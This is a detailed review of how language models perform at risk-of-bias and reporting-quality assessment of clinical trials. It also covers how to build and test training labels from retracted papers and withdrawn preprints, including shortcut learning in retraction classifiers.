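Chintalapati and colleagues built a web tool, ROBOTO2, in which a language model answers RoB 2's signalling questions one at a time. For each question, the tool finds the three most similar paragraphs in the paper and sends them to the model with the question and an explanation of when to choose each answer. The model returns an answer and a reason, and a reviewer can correct both. Ordinary code then applies RoB 2's flowcharts to the answers. The explanation has to cover every allowed answer, because Cochrane's own guidance omits some, and Chintalapati and colleagues found that this may push models towards the answers it does describe.

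Their results support giving the model the whole paper. They tested four models on 245 trials that experts had assessed by hand, and scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.60 with one retrieved paragraph, 0.65 with three and 0.71 with the full text. Retrieval was a weak point, since it placed the experts' chosen passage in the top three in only 45.5% of cases.

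Some evidence is outside the paper, and software should fetch it before the model starts. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) told four chatbots to look up trial protocols. All four failed to retrieve publicly available ones, even after correctly identifying the registration number. Without the protocol, a model would miss the week 12 outcome of the supplement trial.

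Each answer should come with a quoted passage, because a program can check that the passage appears in the source. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs this check and makes its fine-tuned model try again if the quotation is not found. For question 5.2 on the supplement trial, the model would quote "At six weeks" from the abstract and the 12-week outcome from the registry entry.

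A genuine quotation may still not support the answer. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,048 judgements for which human reviewers had recorded supporting quotations. When a model's quotation closely matched the reviewers', its judgement was still wrong in 19% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. Between 32% and 48% of all judgements were correct but came with a quotation that didn't match.

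Huang, Tang and colleagues call these correct judgements blind guesses and take them as a sign that models rely on what they learned in pretraining. But their threshold was strict, since the words common to both quotations had to make up at least 80% of all the words in either. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses fell from 46.5% with a threshold of 90% to 3.1% with a threshold of 10%, so most of its supposed guesses came with a quotation that at least partly overlapped with the reviewers'.

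A model can't quote a passage to show that something is missing, so it also needs "no information" as an allowed answer. Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, used a modified Cochrane tool that deliberately leaves this option out. They instructed the models to answer "probably no" when a paper gave no details of its random sequence. In 30 of the 38 wrong answers on this point, the models correctly stated that the details were missing but then answered "probably yes". The researchers suspect that the word "random" in the paper influenced these answers.

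Models tend to overuse an option such as "no information" when they are given one. Chintalapati and colleagues found this in their strongest models. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the list with Excel's RAND function, but then answered "no information" when asked whether the allocation sequence was random.

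Answering "no information" can lead to a high-risk rating. In domain 4, a model that gives this answer on whether the scorers knew which group each participant was in must then answer whether that knowledge could have influenced the scores and whether it probably did. If it answers "no information" to both, the flowchart gives high risk. In a set of 276 trials, an early version of ROBOTO2 running without human correction rated 101 as high risk, whereas the reviewers who used it gave that rating to 47.

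"Not applicable" needs separate treatment because it means that an earlier answer has made a question irrelevant. A program can work that out without the model. Huang, Lai and colleagues removed the option from their prompt because the model chose it too often.

The program should also make the final judgements. Huang, Tang and colleagues asked models to answer the signalling questions, judge each domain and give an overall judgement, then checked whether each level followed from the one below. This part of their test, LogiMed-RoB, covered 626 assessments from 201 trials. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 98.9% of the conditional questions consistently, and its domain judgements followed from its own answers in 87.6% of cases. But only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. The figure was 29.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.8% for GPT 5.1.

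Huang, Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that compound from step to step. Most of the drop comes from domain 2. Gemini's judgements followed from its answers in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases in domains 1 to 5. The product of these rates is 47%, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five judgements were consistent. Without domain 2, it would be 81%. Domain 2 has the most questions, and the most that apply only after certain answers. A few lines of code can follow those conditions without error. When the team applied the rules with a program, accuracy improved by 2% to 24%, depending on the model.

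Huang, Lai and colleagues made the same change with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials. In domain 4, agreement with their own reviewers rose from 76.3% to 85%. Domain 2 showed a larger gain, from 55% to 95%, on 20 trials where the question was the effect of taking the treatment rather than being assigned to it. But papers rarely report enough about who took the treatment, and the reviewers had rated 19 of the 20 trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would also have scored 95%.

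### When 90% accuracy means nothing

The same problem affects any checklist where one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 100 reporting items and 90 are compliant, meaning the paper reports them adequately. A model that always answers "compliant" is right 90% of the time but misses all ten inadequately reported items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

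κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model's answers were random but kept the same proportions. The model that always outputs "compliant" has pₒ = 0.9. Its expected agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, which is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

A second model might find six of the ten omissions and wrongly flag six of the 90 compliant items. It would also be right 90 times out of 100, but unlike the first model, it would be useful to an editor. It would answer "compliant" 88 times, so pₑ would be 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.804, and kappa would be 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49.

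In the 2024 results of Lai, Ge and colleagues, ChatGPT came close to the useless model in the "other concerns" domain. It was right 90% of the time but found none of the trials that the experts had rated as high risk.

He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, found the pattern on a larger scale. They tested 16 models on 150 trials, each with 37 CONSORT items that two methodologists had labelled as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 80.6% of items, but always answering "compliant" would have scored 69.7%. Its kappa was 0.28, and its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.634, tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the highest. No model's F1 exceeded 0.385 on the non-compliant items, which an editor most needs to find.

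These figures are slightly inconsistent. The best F1 scores given for the three labels, even taken from different models, average 0.617, which is less than the headline 0.634. The exact values therefore deserve some caution, but the discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between compliant items (F1 of about 0.88 for the top models) and non-compliant ones.

The models' most common mistake was to label an omission "not applicable". When an article mentioned no changes to its methods, they concluded that the item on changes didn't apply. CONSORT requires researchers to address the point, so an article that doesn't mention it fails the item. Models also treated a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it from the staff enrolling patients.

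The prompt may have contributed to the low scores. He and colleagues asked each model to read the full text and list only the non-compliant and inapplicable items. They counted every unlisted item as compliant, including any the model had forgotten. Asking about one item at a time would avoid this problem. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, did so with yes-or-no questions and reached 85% accuracy at best. However, they used only abstracts, so the results are little help in judging which prompt is better.

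Kappa can mislead too, because it tends to fall when one category dominates. Nyrhi and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, which depends less on how the answers are spread across categories. For RoB 1, an older Cochrane tool, the same answers gave kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 and AC2 values of 0.51 to 0.55. Recall and the false-alarm rate are easier to interpret than kappa or AC2.

### How closely models agree with reviewers

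In an early test in autumn 2023, Lai, Ge and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude assess 30 trials and compared the answers with the consensus of three experts. ChatGPT was right on 84.5% of judgements and Claude on 89.5%. But the researchers used a modified tool with ten fairly concrete domains, five of them about blinding, and reduced the answers to low or high risk of bias.

Agreement was mostly much lower with RoB 2, which has three levels of risk and more questions that call for judgement. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2's ratings with those in published Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings of OpenAI's o3 with those of the reviewers who first rated each trial and those of a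 new panel that hadn't seen the original ratings.

| Study | Model | When tested | Trials | Agreement on the overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | February 2024 | 100 | 41%, κ 0.22 |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to August 2024 | 20 | 57.5% with Cochrane, 65% with own reviewers |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | up to February 2025 | 29 | 79% and 86% in two runs |
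| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | March–May 2025 | 100 | κ 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | April–May 2025 | 50 | 46%, κ 0.23 with new panel; 36%, κ 0.14 with original reviewers |

The row for Huang, Lai and colleagues covers only the trials judged on the effect of assignment. The kappas are not strictly comparable, since Nyrhi and colleagues gave no partial credit for near misses and the others did. Lai, Lin and Liu report the highest agreement, but they merged "some concerns" with "high risk" when scoring the domains, which makes agreement easier. Even so, their model found only 61% of the domain judgements where reviewers had recorded a concern in its first run, and 53% in its second. Of its 74 disagreements with the reviewers, 55 came from judging the same evidence differently and 19 from extracting different evidence.

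More detailed instructions have not clearly helped. When Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 long extracts from the RoB 2 guidance, with a separate prompt for each domain, agreement was 41% (kappa 0.22). It was 47% (kappa 0.19) with a much shorter prompt that included very little of the guidance, and 42% (kappa 0.28) with one that told the model to reason step by step. The confidence intervals for the kappas overlapped widely. The best-supported reasons for using a structured procedure are therefore that people can check it and that code can apply the rules.

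In a crossover study using CASP, Olsson (2026) reports that two second-year medical students appraised 12 ear, nose and throat trials, once with GPT-4o and once without it, a month apart. GPT-4o also appraised each trial alone. Two specialists then graded the appraisals without knowing who had written them. The three conditions did not differ significantly in the correctness of yes-or-no answers, completeness or overall quality. The accuracy of the written comments varied overall (p = 0.04), but no pair of conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 12 papers and two students, the study can't show that GPT-4o is as good as a student, and second-year students are not a demanding standard.

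None of the models in these studies was still among the strongest by December 2026. Olsson's trial appeared in November 2026 but used a model from 2024, and no model in the table is newer than spring 2025. The most recent models in any of the studies, those tested in LogiMed-RoB, came out in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may well agree better with reviewers on RoB 2, but the LogiMed-RoB results give some reason for doubt, since its models still often drew the wrong judgement from the right passage.

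### When the reviewers disagree

Low agreement with a panel counts against a model only if the panel is a good standard, and for RoB 2 this is doubtful. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which four people independently rated 70 trials and reached a kappa of 0.16 on the overall judgement, lower than the agreement between Claude 2 and the Cochrane reviewers. Sahu makes this one of the main objections to the Claude 2 study in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (2026).

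Gandhi and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement on the same 50 trials. Their new panel and the original reviewers gave the same overall rating to only 54% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.36. A model that copied the panel perfectly would therefore agree with the original reviewers 54% of the time. o3's 36% is still lower, but it looks less bad compared with 54% than with 100%.

The 2025 models mostly differed from the reviewers in one direction, towards harsher ratings, which random disagreement among reviewers doesn't explain. o3 rated 34% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the new panel and 12% for the original reviewers. All four models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues also tended to give harsher ratings than the reviewers. The models may be right to be strict, since the new panel was also stricter than the original reviewers, but agreement scores can't show whether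 they are.

Rereading the trial reports can settle some of these disagreements. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues did this for all 18 domain judgements where Claude 2 and the Cochrane reviewers gave opposite ratings, one low risk and the other high. They agreed with the Cochrane reviewers in six cases, with Claude in none, and would have chosen "some concerns" in the other 12. Claude had given the lower rating in 16 of the 18, whereas the later models tended to give higher ratings than the reviewers. Other mistakes don't depend on anyone's threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes miscounted how many people had entered and finished a trial, and the resulting wrong percentage led to errors in its later answers about missing data.

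Reviewers can also reduce disagreement by writing down how to apply a tool to their particular topic. When Minozzi and colleagues did this for RoB 2 in a second study, their kappa rose from −0.15 in a practice round to 0.42. A developer could put similar instructions in a model's prompt. The instructions would specify, for example, whether to trust an experienced trial team that doesn't describe its randomisation. Cochrane reviewers and Huang, Lai and colleagues' own panel differed on this point.

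A simpler tool may also help. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, tried ROBUST-RCT, a newer instrument with six core items. Three medical students reached a kappa of 0.49 across the items, and four models agreed with the students' consensus at AC2 values of 0.46 to 0.69. The study used only nine trials, and Vidor and colleagues warn that raters who agree more don't necessarily detect more bias.

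After Lai, Lin and Liu finished their study, a journal retracted one of the 29 trials they had used. Over two runs, o3-mini-high had matched the Cochrane reviewers on nine of its ten domain judgements for that trial, and the researchers had counted those matches as correct. The retraction alone doesn't show that the reviewers had misjudged the risk of bias. But to test whether a model finds real flaws, a developer needs papers whose flaws someone has established by means other than reviewers' judgements.

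## Making training labels from retracted and withdrawn papers

Journals have retracted more than 60,000 papers, and researchers have withdrawn thousands of preprints, often with a note explaining the mistake. Developers can use these to collect many flawed papers without paying reviewers. But most retractions follow misconduct or manipulated peer review, which readers may not be able to detect from the text. A model trained on retracted papers can score well by recognising where a paper came from instead of identifying what is wrong with it.

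### Where the labels come from

The largest source is the Retraction Watch Database. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) counted 73,519 records in the copy of 30 October 2026. These covered 62,735 retracted papers, because some records were corrections or expressions of concern and some papers had several records.

Retraction Watch's staff read the notices and assign reason codes from a list of about 110. Retraction Watch defines "Error in Methods" as a mistake in choosing or carrying out an experimental protocol, and "Error in Analyses" as a mistake in evaluating data or in a calculation. If a journal retracted the supplement trial for its missing comparison, "Error in Analyses" would fit. Many codes are unrelated to a study's method, such as "Nonpayment of Fees and/or Refusal to Pay", and some describe only the notice, such as "Notice – Limited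 or No Information".

Most entries have several reason codes, according to Retraction Watch, so a developer who selects papers by one code also gets papers with others. For example, a web page titled *Retraction Watch* shows a record tagged with both "Unreliable Results" and "Fake Peer Review". The current list uses "Compromised Peer Review" instead of "Fake Peer Review". Retraction Watch logs such changes, and a developer who trains on older retractions and tests on newer ones needs to match the old names to the new ones first.

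PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, also flags retractions. Mohasel Arjomandi found that it had flagged 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that have a PubMed number. A journal's retraction notice can be far more informative than a flag or a code, but often isn't. *Retracted* (2023), the notice for a Hindawi paper on diagnosing cancer with machine learning, lists six possible signs of manipulation, including inappropriate citations and interference with peer review, but reports only that the publisher found "one or more" of them. A model trained to reproduce that notice would learn nothing about the paper's method.

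PubPeer is a website for discussing published papers, where readers post concerns that a journal may take years to investigate or may never rule on. A developer can use the comments to find suspect papers, or to check that a supposedly sound paper has no complaints against it.

Withdrawn preprints often come with better explanations. arXiv is a server where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computing, post papers without journal review. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024, with the comments explaining each withdrawal. They used GPT-4 to sort the comments into ten categories, and it reached a weighted F1 of 0.96 on 1,620 hand-labelled comments. The largest category, with 6,018 papers, covers factual, methodological and other critical errors. One author, for example, found that an integral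 converges, contrary to the paper's claim on page 7.

arXiv keeps the earlier versions of withdrawn papers, so a developer can get the text as it stood before the withdrawal. The main drawback for medical appraisal is the subject matter. Authors withdrew 8.0% of papers in differential geometry but only 1.3% in machine learning, and many of the comments concern errors in proofs. A model trained on them would see few clinical trials.

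### From a retraction to a training example

The developer first selects retractions whose reason concerns the method, the analysis or the data. This removes most of the database. *A Taxonomy of Retraction Reasons* (McIntosh and Hudson Vitale) attributes 7.3% of retractions solely to flawed research, and 66% to altered data or problems with the authors' integrity. If the first figure still holds, about 4,600 of the 62,735 retracted papers would qualify. *Retraction Taxonomy v2.0* (McIntosh, Hudson Vitale and Weber-Boer, 2025) sorts the reasons into five groups, one of them called "Flawed Research", which the developer could use as a filter.

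Papers with several codes need a labeling rule. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* classifies a paper as misconduct if any of its codes indicates misconduct, and as error only if all of them indicate error. This rule suits training data because it keeps papers with fabricated data out of the error class, even if they also contain a wrong calculation. A developer should first ignore codes that describe only the process, such as "Investigation by Journal/Publisher", or the rule will also exclude honest errors.

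The notice or comment then has to name a flaw that a reader could find in the paper. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) kept 1,225 WithdrarXiv papers that pass this test. It excluded papers whose comments mention only "some mistakes" or describe flaws outside the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. Even so, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which uses part of this set as a benchmark, warns that the comments may be vague.

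Language models can do much of this reading. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 each sort 16,663 retraction notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear. The two models agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.945), and a third model settled the 297 disagreements. The labels could still be wrong, since both models could misread a vague notice in the same way. The "not fraud" group also mixes honest errors with plagiarism and publishers' mistakes, so a developer would need finer categories.

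Next, the developer matches each selected paper with an unretracted control from the same journal, year and topic, and of the same article type. This matching is needed even when papers are selected by retraction reason, because the reason and the journal are related. In *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*, 32.4% of the papers retracted for misconduct came from journals outside Journal Citation Reports, a major journal index, compared with 12.8% of those retracted for error. Article type matters because Mohasel Arjomandi found that journals almost never retract reviews, so a model could lower its training loss just by classifying reviews as unretracted. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of tables fabricated by AI, matched real and fabricated papers by field and format for the same reason.

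The developer also has to remove every sign of the retraction. Journals often put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title and a watermark on each page. Thelwall accidentally included three papers with that prefix among supposedly unretracted ones, and language models called them retracted in eight of nine answers. Some publishers replace the article with the retraction notice. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, dropped 68 of 2,270 papers for this reason.

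Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, excluded papers whose title or abstract contained words such as "notice", "editor" or "publisher". They also filtered the controls for "retraction", which can remove sound papers that use the word in its biological sense. A copy saved before the retraction avoids most of these problems. The controls should come from the same archive, in the same file format, and be cleaned the same way, or the formatting will reveal which papers were retracted.

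The developer then splits the pairs by date, training on earlier retractions and testing on later ones. Each retracted paper should stay on the same side of the split as its control. The labels also need a cut-off date. A paper published in 2019 and retracted in 2025 counted as unretracted in 2024, so a realistic test of a 2024 model has to use the labels as they stood in 2024. Mohasel Arjomandi did this by calculating every predictor as of 31 January 2024 and comparing the predictions with retractions up to October 2026.

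The last step is fine-tuning. Fletcher and Stevenson trained their models to answer only "yes" or "no". A developer who wants a model that can appraise papers would also train it to write an explanation, ideally one based on the notice or the author's comment.

### Pub-Guard-LLM

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a model to give both a label and an explanation. They took biomedical articles published between 2000 and 2025 from PubMed and labelled as fraudulent any that PubMed listed as retracted, whatever the reason. The main set had 10,000 articles for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and about a quarter of them were retracted. Four further test sets of about 300 articles each covered breast, lung, ovarian and colorectal cancer, which the training data excluded.

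The model received the title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal, but not the full text. Chen and colleagues added reputation ratings based on each author's h-index (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each), each institution's average citations, and the journal's rank by impact factor. They converted the numbers into words from "very low" to "very high". They wrote "null" for missing ratings, which improved the results because missing ratings were more common among weaker articles.

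A larger model, Mistral Large, wrote the explanations for training. Chen and colleagues gave it each article's details and correct label but not the journal's notice, so its explanations were guesses about why the journal had acted. For a retracted article, they instructed it to make "a firm case for why it has issues and should be retracted". Members of the research team read 45 of the explanations and judged 71.1% to be coherent and relevant.

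Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to minimise

L = L(label) + λ L(explanation)

where the first term penalises a wrong label and the second penalises departures from Mistral's explanation. They set λ to 1, which gives the two terms equal weight.

The finished system has three modes. In the plain mode, the model judges the article from its details alone. In the retrieval mode, it also receives related unretracted articles from PubMed to compare with the article's claims. In the debate mode, a model trained on unretracted articles defends the article, a model trained on retracted ones attacks it, and a third model decides.

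| System | F1 on main test set | Average F1 on all five test sets | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mode | 70.7 | 75.3 | 83.6% |
| Retrieval mode | 69.8 | 76.8 | 81.0% |
| Debate mode | 70.1 | 75.3 | 88.7% |
| Best fine-tuned baseline (Gatortron + PEARL) | 66.3 | 72.2 | not given |
| Best baseline without fine-tuning (Bio-Llama) | 37.7 | 48.5 | not given |

The best fine-tuned baseline, which combines a medical language model with a small model that reads the metadata, gives only a label. The four baselines without fine-tuning averaged between 16.9 and 48.5, but marking every article as fraudulent would have averaged about 47. Chen and colleagues excluded GPT-4o and Mistral Large from the comparison because they frequently passed every article.

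Precision, calculated from F1 and recall, was about 61% in the plain mode on the main test set, so roughly four in ten flags were wrong. The model flagged about 16% of the unretracted articles. If only 0.2% of articles were retracted, which is today's yearly rate, about one flag in 100 would be correct at the same error rates.

Much of the model's performance came from the added reputation ratings. Without them, F1 on the validation set fell from 69.5 to 59.8. The model also did worse on articles by highly rated authors and institutions, where reputation is misleading if the article is bad.

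Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the explanations from 1 to 10 for relevance and coherence. Their model's explanations scored higher than every baseline's except OpenScholar's, which was the worst at detecting retracted articles. Three doctors then assessed 30 articles, ten for each mode. They generally found the explanations reliable but often disagreed with the debate mode's verdicts. One objected to discrediting an author "simply because they have a low H factor", and pointed out that a poor abstract is not evidence of fraud. Another wanted an analysis of the quality of the science and found none. Chen and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o or the doctors whether an explanation matched the journal's reason for the retraction, so the grades don't show that the model had found the flaw.

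### Later classifiers and their controls

Later studies left out much of the reputation data, but their results depend heavily on the choice of controls.

| Study | Papers to detect | Controls | Text used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher and Stevenson | Retracted for any reason | Same journal and year | Title and abstract, with metadata | 68% |
| Markowitz | Retracted for fraud | Same journal and year, 98% also same topic | Full text | 76% |
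| Scancar and colleagues | Retracted paper-mill papers on cancer | Mostly elite journals and countries with few or no paper-mill retractions | Title and abstract | 91% |

All three used equal numbers of retracted and control papers, so guessing would score 50%.

Fletcher and Stevenson used 9,028 articles from 2000 to 2020. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 scored 68.2%, barely better than the 67.1% of a support vector machine, a much older method. When they removed one feature at a time from the older classifiers, accuracy fell least without the abstract (to 65.5%) and most without the publication year (to 64.1%). The differences are small, but if a model is judging methods, removing the abstract should reduce its accuracy most.

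Surprisingly, the year mattered even though each control came from the same year as its retracted paper. It may have helped the classifiers interpret the citation count, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. The classifiers could also have used the citation count itself to identify retracted papers. Fletcher and Stevenson collected the counts in July 2024, after the retractions, and Mohasel Arjomandi found that retracted papers received 1.3 times as many citations as their controls before retraction but 0.47 times as many two years after it.

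Markowitz compared the full texts of 800 fraudulent papers and 800 controls. A program that counted words in more than 100 categories was right 71.6% of the time, and one that used single words and two-word phrases was right 75.6% of the time. The fraudulent papers had fewer adjectives, fewer words such as "but" and "without", and more references to the past. Neither program checked the numbers or the study design. A developer whose appraiser scores 75% on papers like these therefore can't assume the appraiser has learned anything about methods.

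Scancar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to detect papers from paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers. In the internal test, the model found 87% of the paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the controls. In a second test, on 3,094 suspected papers from lists compiled by image experts, its accuracy was 93%. The model also flagged 72% of 873 other papers that earlier researchers had reported for problems such as misidentified cell lines, which suggests that it learned something beyond Retraction Watch's labels.

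But Scancar and colleagues didn't match their controls by journal or country. A third of the controls came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third from four elite journals including *Cell*, and most of the rest were highly cited Taiwanese papers. They chose these to avoid including undetected paper-mill papers, which is a risk when matching within a badly affected journal. As a result, the model may partly have learned to distinguish elite or Nordic abstracts from ordinary ones. The second test can't rule this out, because its controls came from the same countries and journals.

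The model could also have learned to recognise Chinese scientific writing, and the two tests do little to rule this out because few of their control papers were Chinese. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90% of the paper-mill papers the model missed were from China, compared with 47% of all the papers tested. But with so few Chinese controls, nearly all the Chinese papers must have been paper-mill papers. If so, around 90% of the paper-mill papers were Chinese, and the model missed Chinese ones about as often as others. The low number of false alarms is no more reassuring, because the tests included almost no ordinary Chinese papers.

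The model flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. If the share were 3%, an earlier estimate for all of biomedicine, the same error rates would make about 60% of the flags wrong. The researchers also excluded clinical trials, so the model is little help in appraising the supplement trial.

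### What the labels leave out

An unretracted paper isn't necessarily sound. Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers have serious flaws and journals have retracted 20 of them. A developer who labels the 20 as bad and the rest as good mislabels 180 flawed papers. These make up only 1.8% of the 9,980 papers labeled good, and mislabeling them would do little harm if they resembled the 20 retracted papers.

To see why, let x be a paper's text and metadata, and let c(x) be the probability that a journal retracts a flawed paper with those features. If journals retract only flawed papers, then

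P(retracted | x) = c(x) × P(flawed | x)

If c(x) were 0.1 for every paper, a model trained on retractions would give probabilities ten times too low but still rank the papers correctly.

Suppose that 40 of the 200 flawed papers contain fabricated images and 160 contain a wrong analysis like the supplement trial's. Journals have retracted 18 of the 40 but only 2 of the 160. Then c is 0.45 for fabricated images and 0.0125 for wrong analyses, so a model that learned the labels perfectly would rate a wrong analysis as 36 times less likely to be a problem than a fabricated image. If the model flagged exactly the 40 papers with fabricated images, it would find 18 of the 20 retracted papers, a recall of 90%, but only 40 of the 200 flawed papers, a recall of 20%. A test based on retractions would show only the 90%.

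The split between images and analyses is invented, but the reasons for real retractions are similarly lopsided. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* attributes 87.3% of retractions to misconduct and 6.1% to honest error. Of the 254 nursing papers retracted in 2023, 247 had compromised peer review. Without Hindawi's mass retraction, the share for misconduct falls to 66.9%. *Retractions in Rheumatology* attributes 75.3% of retractions to misconduct and 14.9% to data errors without misconduct. Retraction rates also differ widely between publishers such as Elsevier and Hindawi, so a model can learn to predict retractions from a paper's publisher.

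The figure of 1.8% also depends on the assumption that only 2% of papers are seriously flawed. If the share were 40%, which is the low end of the estimates for unreliable papers, 3,980 of the 9,980 "good" labels would be wrong. No choice of controls would fully solve this problem, but a developer could have experts appraise a sample of the controls to estimate how many are seriously flawed.

### Checking what a classifier has learned

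A developer can test for these shortcuts by changing what the model sees or which papers it has to judge. The simplest check is to remove the author names, affiliations, journal and year, retrain the model and measure the loss in accuracy. A model trained on the metadata alone provides a baseline, since an appraiser that does no better has probably gained nothing from reading the paper. Removing metadata isn't enough, because the wording still carries traces of where a paper came from, so a word-counting program like Markowitz's is a useful second baseline.

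Testing in a new field shows whether the model relies on topics. Scancar and colleagues' paper-mill papers often concerned microRNAs and lung cancer, and a model that relies on those topics won't find a bad psychology paper. A model that has learned why separate tests within each group don't show a difference between groups should recognise that mistake in either field. Chen and colleagues' cancer sets test this only weakly, because the diseases were new but the field was still biomedicine. The higher F1 scores on those sets don't show that the model generalised well, because the sets contained a higher proportion of retracted articles. Flagging every article would give an F1 score of 56 on the lung cancer set and 37 on the main test set.

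Testing on later years can expose a shortcut that worked only for a while. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked biomedical papers by their journals' past retraction rates, using the records available on 30 September 2023. Journals later retracted 6.8% of the top 1,000, many of them in the mass retractions of late 2023. When Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the ranking with the records of 31 January 2024, after that wave, journals later retracted only 0.1% of the top 1,000. A random split would have hidden the problem by putting papers from the same wave into both training and testing.

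Citations of retracted papers remained a more reliable signal over time. Papers that cited an already retracted paper had about three times the odds of later retraction as others from the same journal and year. But 84% of the papers that journals later retracted cited no retracted paper, and a citation doesn't show whether the citing paper's method is sound.

Testing on one reason code at a time comes closest to showing whether a model understands methods. The developer would measure recall separately for papers retracted only for "Error in Analyses" and papers retracted only for "Compromised Peer Review", with matched controls for each group. A model that judges methods should have clearly higher recall on the first group. Equal recall would suggest that the model relies on a shortcut but wouldn't prove it, because papers with manipulated reviews may also have bad methods.

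Papers that Retraction Watch codes as "Retract and Replace" allow a stricter test. The journal retracted each of these papers and replaced it with a new version, which usually has the same authors, journal and topic. If the replacement corrects an error of method, a model that can recognize the error should flag the original but not the replacement. A developer would have to remove any mention of the earlier version and check that the correction fixed the flaw.

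## Training a model to find and explain specific flaws

Developers can train a model to write specific criticisms using planted errors, conference reviews, expert risk-of-bias judgements or authors' admissions of error. Fine-tuning on conference reviews has mainly taught models to rate papers the way human reviewers do. In an independent test, two small reviewer models found almost none of the planted errors. Reinforcement learning that checks each criticism separately has worked better, but mostly on machine-learning papers and with other language models doing the checking.

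### From a verdict to a criticism

A classifier trained on retractions can mark the supplement trial as suspicious, but an editor can't do much with that. A useful criticism would quote the two p-values, point out that the researchers never compared the groups, and explain that their conclusion depends on that comparison. The editor could then check each part against the paper.

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have less reason to trust a model's verdicts on new problems if they don't know which error it found. They assembled five datasets of worked solutions, in fields from medicine to coding, in which experts marked the errors. They also describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw a model's written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than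 they did unaided.

What a model learns to write depends on where the example criticisms come from:

| Source | What the model learns to produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | A description of the flaw that someone wrote into the paper | Real flaws may look different |
| Conference reviews | A full review with ratings | Many criticisms are wrong or minor |
| Risk-of-bias judgements | A rating for one domain, with a quotation | Covers only what the checklist covers |
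| Authors' statements | The flaw that the author admits | Short, and mostly about proofs |

Authors' statements are probably the most trustworthy of these, since few authors withdraw a paper over an error they didn't make. But the largest collection, WithdrarXiv's withdrawal comments, covers few clinical trials, and none of the reviewer models below was trained on it. Some developers use authors' replies to reviewers instead. *ActReview* (2026), for example, used them to guide its training data. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider such replies a noisy guide to which criticisms are right. An author who wants a paper accepted may well concede a mistaken criticism or dispute a correct one.

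### Planted errors and their sound originals

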